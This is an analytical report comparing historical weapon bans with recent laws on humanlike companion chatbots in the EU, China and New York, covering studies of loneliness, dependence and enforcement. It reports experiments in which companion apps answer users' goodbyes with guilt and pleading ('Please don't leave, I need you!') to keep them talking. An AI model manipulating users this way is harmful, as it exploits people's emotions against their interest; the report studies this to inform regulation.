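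Many people may not miss humanlike features. In two studies by Anthis and colleagues, one with 628 Americans and the other with 3,646 people in four countries, participants rated chatbots that behaved like companions as slightly less likable and less trustworthy. But they were reading other people's conversations, and someone who pays for a companion presumably wants the behaviour that these readers rated lower.

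### What the experiments say about harm

The case for a ban also depends on whether humanlike features hurt people. In the clearest experiment, reported in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), simulated users said goodbye 200 times to each of six companion apps. Five apps responded with guilt, pleading or another tactic to keep the user talking in an average of 37% of cases, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. A companion app can evidently work without this feature, though Flourish also had no advertisements or paid extras and so had less reason to keep users from leaving.

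The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The groups differed only in the chatbot's reply. When it replied with a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. They stayed for 42 seconds when it replied, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" and for 98 seconds when it said "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

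This design isolates the feature, and the result suggests that a ban on simulated emotion would not cover the most effective hook, which doesn't claim any emotion. A rule like China's, which forbids prolonging a conversation after the user asks to leave, fits the evidence better. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, while enjoyment did not. Still, staying an extra minute or so is much less serious than becoming emotionally dependent.

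*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied dependence more directly. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

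People with the engaging voice ended the trial slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Heavy users were lonelier and more dependent, but they had chosen how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The comparison of voices also adjusts for time spent, which could hide harm caused by longer use, because the engaging voice kept people talking longest (6.2 minutes a day, versus 4.4 for text). Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT itself made anyone more or less lonely.

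*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a later trial that varied the humanlike feature more precisely. The researchers adjusted a Llama model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly, and 2,028 British adults talked to it every weekday for four weeks. A smaller study had confirmed that the adjustment did not impair other abilities, such as coherence. The effects on people depended on both the strength of the feature and the length of exposure. These results are more useful to a lawmaker than a comparison of whole products, because they suggest that weak and strong relationship-seeking may need different rules.

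Most research on AI companions and loneliness compares a companion with some other activity, so it tests the whole product rather than any one feature. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) is a partial exception because it includes an experiment comparing a companion with an assistant that showed no empathy. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reduction in loneliness to users feeling heard, so a ban on empathy could remove part of the benefit.

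That benefit looks weaker in longer trials. In a two-week experiment with 296 new university students, only those who texted another student became less lonely (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Loneliness fell by about 9% in that group, and by about 2% both among students who used a supportive chatbot and among those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal (404 Media, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). A four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults found that chatbot conversations may leave people lonelier (Osmonbekov, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 2026).

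Companion chatbots may be less addictive than many critics assume. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games. Four weeks after the 21-day trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But people assigned to a chatbot may differ from those who seek one out.

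Studies of people who chose to use a companion are more worrying but can't establish the cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with people. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* surveyed 666 Chinese users and found that those who saw their companion as more human were also more dependent on it, though the dependence could also have led them to see it that way.

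The effects of humanlike design may also depend on culture. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) made a chatbot more humanlike. They found that people in every country they sampled noticed the change, but a design that raised trust or engagement in one country could lower it in another.

There is therefore good evidence that particular messages can keep people in a conversation, but much weaker evidence that humanlike features make them dependent. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, similarly treats dependency as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured as a causal effect across the population. The main experiments also recruited adults, whereas New York's ban and China's strictest rule protect minors, so lawmakers who want to protect children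 are largely extrapolating from adults.

### Putting a removed persona back

A company that stops its chatbot from acting like a person usually leaves the model able to do so, and the persona takes little work to bring back. In their Gemini experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues used the same model for both groups and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. They told the humanlike version that it was sentient, had a body and a past, and should agree to go for a run if the user suggested one. A small company that builds a companion on another developer's model can write a similar prompt in minutes.

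Users can also restore a persona by asking the chatbot to play a girlfriend or simply by treating it as one. Singh and colleagues cite research in which conversations with emotionally vulnerable users caused a model to depart from its usual assistant persona. A banned persona may therefore return most easily for the people the ban is meant to protect.

Developers have the least control over open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Cheng and colleagues needed only three hours to make such a model less humanlike, and someone could probably reverse the training about as quickly. The developer cannot recall copies already downloaded.

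An auditor therefore has to test the finished product, with its system prompt and memory on, rather than the model underneath. They should hold long conversations, record the product's version and repeat the test after updates. The law also has to set how far an auditor may coax the chatbot. A chatbot that declares its love in the third message is a clearer violation than one that does so after an hour of determined prompting. The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes deals with this by covering results that are "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible".

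Some features are invisible even to a patient tester. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes a month-long trial in which nine of the researchers' colleagues used a companion chatbot called Lita. Two of its three layers of long-term memory never built up knowledge as designed, because the software looked for spaces between words, which Japanese text doesn't have. The colleagues still rated Lita's memory of earlier conversations above the midpoint of the scale, and the researchers found the fault only by checking the logs and source code.

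An investigator enforcing New York's limit on using old personal information would have trouble detecting violations from conversations alone, because a chatbot might use what a child said last week to shape its replies without mentioning it. The investigator could demand the company's logs, but if a teenager runs a downloaded companion on a home computer, no company would have logs to provide.

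## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases. The Hague declarations and the EU's prohibitions have separate rows because their definitions differ.

| Ban | Definition test | Acts banned | Stage when banned | Left outside the ban | Means of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Construction (how the bomb is delivered) | Use | Hardly used | Wars involving a non-party | No inspections | Expired in 1905. Bombing of cities followed. |
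| Gas shells, 1899 | Purpose | Use | Not yet built | Gas from cylinders | No inspections | Collapsed in the First World War |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Effect, with examples of construction | Use | In colonial use | Police and hunters | Anyone can examine a bullet | Mostly held between states |
| Environmental warfare, 1977 | Purpose and effect | Use | One secret programme | Peaceful uses and small effects | Complaints to the UN | No formal complaints, little demand |
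| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Purpose | Use and transfer | Prototypes and first products | Rangefinders, incidental blinding | No inspections | Held, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Sterile seeds, from 1999 | Mostly effect | Varies: field tests, registration, sale | Patented, no product | Research | Sow the seed | Never sold |
| Autonomous weapons, talks since 2014 | Behaviour | None yet | Some in service | Undecided | None agreed | No ban |
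| EU: manipulation, 2025 | Purpose or effect, plus harm | Sale and use | Chatbots widespread | Lawful persuasion | Complaints, company files | Simulated emotion mostly legal |
| EU: emotion recognition at work, 2025 | Purpose, limited by type of data | Sale and use | On sale | Medical and safety uses | Complaints, company files | Analysis of text still allowed |
| China: companions, 2026 | Purpose and effect, plus a flat ban on virtual partners for minors | Offering the service | Text apps widespread, robots new | Tutors and work tools | Company reports, app stores | Large firms removed more than required |
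| New York: minors, 2026 | Mostly behaviour | Offering the features | Widespread | Verified adults, single-topic tools | Anyone can open an account | Starts 1 January 2027 |

No single factor compared here separates the bans that held from those that failed. The bans on gas shells and blinding lasers both defined the weapon by its purpose, but armies went on to fire gas shells and have apparently not used blinding lasers. Acting early doesn't guarantee success either. Nobody had gas shells in 1899, yet the ban on them collapsed. Britain was already firing expanding bullets at that time but later gave them up.

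### How badly someone wants the banned thing

States may simply ban what they don't need. M. W. Royse concluded in 1928 that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness" (quoted in Crootof 2015, *The Killer Robots Are Here*).

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, add that states weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, which can mean a cruel injury, danger to civilians or a threat to political stability. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states that have them keep them because nothing else is as powerful. Gas has some military value because it forces an enemy to fight in masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight, but most states have given it up.

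The horror a technology provokes does not reliably predict whether it will be banned, because people judge horror inconsistently. Scharre and Lamberth point out that police may use riot control agents on a crowd, but an army may not use them on enemy soldiers. Horror also explains little about bans outside war. Sterile seed injured nobody, and campaigners had to make it seem threatening by calling it "terminator".

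Fear of retaliation may matter more than horror or law. Scharre and Lamberth note that Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with gas. They conclude that an agreement's legal status makes little or no difference to whether it succeeds. But fear of retaliation did not stop Germany from using gas in 1915 against countries that went on to use it themselves, so the threat may deter only armies that have already seen what such retaliation is like.

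Crootof lists eight qualities that make a ban more likely to succeed:

- The weapon causes unnecessary suffering.
- It cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians.
- It is not very effective.
- Armies can reach the same goal by other means.
- The ban is clear and narrow.
- An earlier rule already covers something similar.
- The public cares and campaigners are active.
- Enough states commit themselves, including those that make or use the weapon.

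When she applied the list to autonomous weapons in 2015, only the campaigning clearly favoured a ban. She also argues against relying on campaigning alone, since decades of it have not rid the world of nuclear weapons.

The availability of substitutes best matches the pattern of cases in the table. Armies could replace expanding bullets with jacketed ones and blinding lasers with dazzlers, and seed companies could use hybrids and contracts. Nobody has an equally good substitute for a drone that keeps working when an enemy jams its radio. General assistants can do without professing love, but this would be harder for companion apps.

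However, good substitutes are easier to identify after a ban has succeeded. In 1899 Britain's delegate insisted that ordinary bullets would not stop a charging enemy, but within months the British army had gone back to using them for the Boer War. A company that calls a feature indispensable may also be wrong, or may be saying so as a bargaining tactic.

### Does it help to act before a weapon spreads?

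Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, examines six traits that may make a weapon easier or harder to regulate: how effective it is, how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it, whether doctors can treat its wounds by normal methods, how far it upsets the balance of power, and how notorious it is.

The medical trait fits glass fragments and blinding lasers, which cause injuries that army surgeons cannot treat in the usual way, but it does not fit artificial floods, seeds or software. Notoriety applies to more fields. The deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots gave American legislators notorious cases of harm, which campaigners against autonomous weapons have mostly lacked.

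Watts also expects weapons that upset the balance of power to be hard to control. Powerful states often try to ban such weapons to protect their own lead, but they seldom succeed. The medieval church failed to ban the crossbow, which threatened mounted nobles, and Britain failed to ban submarines. The successful ban on blinding lasers is a partial exception. American forces feared losing the advantage that good optics gave them, but the United States was also giving up its own laser weapons.

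Watts sees a weaker link between deployment and resistance to a ban than the case for early bans requires. States have sometimes accepted limits on weapons they had not yet fielded, and widely deployed weapons tend to be harder to ban. But he calls the link "tenuous" because many states eventually banned landmines and cluster munitions after armies had stockpiled them in huge numbers. Those bans took a long time, and the largest military powers did not join them.

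Novelty can even work against a ban. Scharre and Lamberth explain that a state can more easily give up a new weapon if its forces do not yet depend on it and it has no advocates inside the army. But the state also does not know what it is giving up, and may prefer to keep the option of using it. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, similarly thought that states were unlikely to accept specific limits on AI weapons soon, mainly because they were still unsure how effective the weapons would be. Crootof had expected resistance because some autonomous weapons had already proved useful. Both forecasts were right, although the war in Ukraine has since made Crootof's reason look stronger.

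### Clear rules and few actors

Scharre and Lamberth argue that states follow simple bans better than complicated ones. "No gas" is easy to remember, and violations are easy to spot. Rules that allowed bombers and submarines to attack some targets but not others broke down in both world wars, as armies and navies gradually widened the list of targets.

The bullet declaration fits this account. The laser protocol fits less well, because the slogan "no blinding lasers" is simple but the text is full of qualifications about binoculars and combat functions. Scharre and Lamberth observe something similar in the landmine treaty, where the main rule sounds absolute and the drafters put the exceptions into the definitions. A ban may therefore need a simple summary more than a simple text. China's ban on virtual partners for minors has such a summary, while its ban on inducing dependence does not.

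A ban's clarity seems to matter mostly when a party is tempted to break it. ENMOD, the 1977 treaty on environmental warfare, has neither a simple text nor a well-known slogan, yet nobody has formally accused a party of breaking it.

Scharre and Lamberth recommend that bans made in advance define a weapon by its intended purpose, because technical details change. The 1899 gas declaration only partly supports this, because both its technical limit to projectiles and its purpose test left loopholes. The bullet declaration gave technical examples that still describe the banned bullet more than a century later. Technical wording can last if the thing it describes is simple and changes slowly, but chatbots are complex and change quickly.

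The number of actors who must cooperate also matters. Campaigners against sterile seed could concentrate on a few large companies, and three companies removed characters from China's biggest chatbots. Many more countries and armed groups can obtain cheap drones. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, calls AI weapons too consequential to ignore but "too diffuse to ban outright".

However, having few parties does not guarantee that a ban will hold. A handful of great powers could have kept the gas declaration but did not. A large membership can also be misleading, because a treaty with 150 members may leave out the few states that make the weapon.

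Trabucco also cites expanding bullets as evidence that the law is fragile when enforcement is weak. The record gives this only limited support, since Coupland and Loye knew of no proven breach of the declaration. Weak enforcement matters most when states want the weapon in question.

### Failed bans as foundations

A ban that fails at first can still shape later law. The 1868 ban on exploding bullets gave delegates a model for the ban on expanding bullets, and the same concern about needless suffering led to the 1980 ban on undetectable fragments. When a new weapon has no victims yet, campaigners can also point to the harm done by an older one. The Red Cross did this when it put a picture of soldiers blinded by gas on the cover of its brochure about lasers.

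Even the ban on bombing from balloons had some later influence. When French aircraft bombed German factories in 1915, France justified the raid by saying the factories made poison gas, so it evidently felt it needed an excuse. A commission of jurists drafted rules of air warfare in 1923. The major powers never adopted them, but a Tokyo court treated them as customary law in 1963, when it ruled on the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

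The newer cases partly follow the same pattern. India and Brazil passed laws against sterile seed after the UN's recommendation, and New York enacted a ban much like the one California's governor had vetoed a year earlier. The EU added a precise rule on fake nudes to a list that began with a vague rule on manipulation.

This is a good reason not to write off a weak first attempt, but it is a poor way to predict which bans will work. If any later rule counts as a benefit of an earlier failure, almost no ban can count as useless. Harm can also continue during the delay. States did not agree on detailed treaty rules for air attacks on targets on land until 1977, after bombers had destroyed dozens of cities. And some first attempts are not followed up. ENMOD's parties have not held a review conference since 1992.

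### Telling permitted uses from banned ones

Nearly every technology in the table has legitimate uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why some bans worked. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* splits dual use into two variables.

**Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. It depends on what the two versions look like, whether they need different factories and development, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how fast one can become the other. When it is low, inspectors need to look more closely.

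**Integration** is how widely the technology is built into armed forces and the economy. When integration is high, close inspection is more dangerous to the inspected country, because inspectors checking one item can learn about many others.

A technology that is easy to distinguish and not very integrated gives negotiators few problems. One that is hard to distinguish and highly integrated falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where states need intrusive inspections to trust each other but find them too risky to allow. When only one of these obstacles is present, a deal is difficult but possible. Nuclear technology, for example, is hard to distinguish because the same plant can enrich fuel for a reactor or a bomb, but it is isolated from the rest of the economy, so states let inspectors in.

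A technology can move between these positions. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections inside both programmes, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets stood on large open pads. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

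By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s armies, shipping companies and surveyors were using satellites.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 weapon technologies. Of the five they put in the dead zone, only biological weapons were covered by an agreement, and that treaty has no verification system. They place drones in the dead zone from 2006, when cheap civilian models began to look much like military ones.

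The placements below adapt their variables to other bans. They are based on how easily an outsider can tell a banned use from a permitted one, whether or not either is military.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell banned from permitted? | How widely is it built in? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers | Civilian from military: usually. Blinding weapon from rangefinder: often not. | Very widely, in armies and industry |
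| Sterile seeds | Yes, within about a season. Trait switches are harder. | Hardly at all, though seed in general is everywhere |
| Autonomous weapons | No, because the same drone can attack with or without approval | Increasingly, and the parts are in ordinary products |
| Companion chatbots | Claims of a human past: usually. Empathy or hidden use of memory: often not. | Very widely, if general assistants count |

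Sterile seeds are the easiest case and autonomous weapons the hardest, which matches what happened to each. Crootof gives an early example of the problem with autonomy. Reports conflicted about whether South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun could fire on its own, and only its operators could know how they had set it.

Vaynman and Volpe rate lasers as easy to distinguish, which is reasonable if the question is whether a laser is military or civilian. But Protocol IV bans only one kind of military laser, which is hard to tell from a rangefinder. If the question is whether a banned laser can be told from a permitted one, lasers belong close to the dead zone. The ban has apparently held anyway, without inspections, because few armies wanted the weapon. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology decides everything, and this case suggests that low demand can make up for poor verification.

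Companion chatbots also seem to belong in the dead zone, but the reason high integration matters there largely doesn't apply to them. A state fears inspection because the inspector works for a rival who may one day attack it. A regulator that examines a company's logs doesn't plan to compete with the company, and the law can punish officials who leak its secrets. High integration still causes a different problem, because a rule aimed at companion apps can also affect an AI maths tutor.

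### Why rules on companies are different

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, and they can usually withdraw. A company has no vote on a law and must follow it as long as it sells where the law applies. But it can lobby beforehand and sue afterwards, which is why New York's law went through so many changes before it passed and may face more in court.

Pressure from rivals also works differently. An army may hold back from using gas because its enemy would respond with gas. A company that makes companion chatbots doesn't fear that kind of retaliation, and it loses customers to competitors if it stops its chatbot from pleading with users to stay. A law can help a company that would prefer to behave better, but only if officials also enforce it against competitors.

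Checking for a banned feature is much easier in consumer products than in most weapons. An inspector, a journalist or a parent can buy a talking bear or open a chatbot account and test it, while outsiders can't test a missile this way. However, the result is only reliable until the next software update, which may change how the product behaves.

Demand for affectionate AI companions is also spread among millions of people. An army that decides to abandon a weapon can order its soldiers to comply, but people who lose a companion can look for a replacement, as some users did when ByteDance removed characters from its main chatbot. They can use a foreign service or run an open model at home, and regulators may never notice.

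Some proposals for AI treaties avoid these difficulties by controlling the inputs to AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban, led by the United States and China, on building AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The draft agreement would forbid using more than 10^24 calculations to train any model. Inspectors would track the specialised chips that such training needs, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site.

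That method works only if the banned activity requires thousands of expensive chips. It cannot stop someone from creating a simulated girlfriend, which takes only a paragraph of instructions to an existing model.

Such changes are easy to make, which helps lawmakers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, discuss the argument that companies can comply with AI laws market by market, keeping the same model everywhere and changing only the documents that go with it. A persona is nearly as easy to change by location. A small jurisdiction can therefore demand a different chatbot without asking a company to train a new model. But because the company can limit the change to that jurisdiction, it has little reason to extend it to the rest of the world.

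### Banning uses or banning capabilities

In the same survey, Schwab and colleagues examined rules relevant to general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. They left out the United States and China. They found 127 provisions that prohibit something, and these address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do.

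The preference is understandable because banning a use leaves the technology available for everything else, which does less damage to legitimate work. A ban on a capability can prohibit many uses that nobody objects to, as Tennessee's proposal on training AI for emotional support might have done.

Schwab and colleagues see a drawback in bans on use: they can be enforced only after harm occurs. That is often true, but it depends on how the ban is worded. The EU bans the use of AI to read workers' emotions, for example, and an authority can enforce that ban without showing that any worker was harmed.

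Feature bans fall somewhere between the two. New York restricts what a company offers to minors, not what its model can do. The EU's rule on fake nudes comes closer to banning a capability, because it can apply based on what an image generator will foreseeably produce. Both rules let an authority act on the results of a product test without first finding a victim.

The survey also found that 27 of 39 absolute bans, despite their strict wording, named no way to detect a breach. Most absolute bans are in criminal laws or ethical charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or embarrassment. Conditional bans more often belong to a regulatory system whose supervisors already monitor the companies.

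The weapon treaties have a similar weakness, but it may matter less because doctors would notice hundreds of soldiers with burnt retinas. A child's growing attachment to a chatbot leaves no such visible evidence, so a law that doesn't specify how to detect violations may go unenforced without anyone realising.

### Proposals that disappeared

All these comparisons are biased, because historians mostly study cases that produced a treaty, a law or at least a long negotiation. People forget the proposals that nobody took up. If the forgotten proposals mostly concerned features that somebody badly wanted, a list of known bans makes banning look easier than it is.

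Vaynman and Volpe reduced this problem by starting from a list of weapon technologies instead of a list of treaties, and by including talks that failed. They also left out parts and general tools, such as microprocessors. Nobody has agreed to limit those, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it was. But governments rarely record ideas that an official rejected informally, and no data set can include the unrecorded ones.

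There is also a bias in the other direction, because some weapons disappear without a ban and nobody counts them as successes for restraint. During the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that enemy troops tortured and killed soldiers they caught with one. Scharre and Lamberth also count anti-satellite weapons as a case in which the superpowers held back without a formal agreement, whereas Vaynman and Volpe treat the same weapons as an arms race that negotiators failed to stop. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether restraint occurred, as well as about what caused it.

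It is harder to tell whether a ban is the reason a weapon goes unused. Decades without use may be only weak evidence that the ban worked. Suppose a weapon is so unpopular that, without a ban, there is an 80% chance that no army would use it in the next 30 years, and that an effective ban raises this chance to 95%. Thirty years without use would then be only about 1.2 times as likely under an effective ban as under a useless one (95 ÷ 80).

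Now suppose companies badly want a feature, so the chance that it stays off the market is 5% without a ban and 60% with an effective one. That outcome is 12 times as likely with an effective ban as without one (60 ÷ 5). These figures are invented, but the difference between the two examples is why ENMOD's clean record is such weak evidence.

The evidence is stronger when someone had a plan and dropped it. The US Army had signed a contract for its laser rifle, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme on the day negotiators settled the text of the ban. Doubts about the rifle's usefulness also contributed, but this is still better evidence than anything in ENMOD's history. The Chinese companies similarly removed features that had users, and did so within about two weeks of the rules taking effect.

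Another approach is to compare places with and without a ban. Sterile seed, for example, never went on sale in places that banned it, or in the United States, which had no ban.

A much closer comparison will be possible in New York from January. Researchers can open identical accounts in Buffalo and across the state line in Pennsylvania, say the same things to the same chatbot, and count how often it claims to have feelings. If the counts differ, the law is the most likely reason. If companies remove the features in both states, the comparison will show no difference, even though the law may have had its largest effect.
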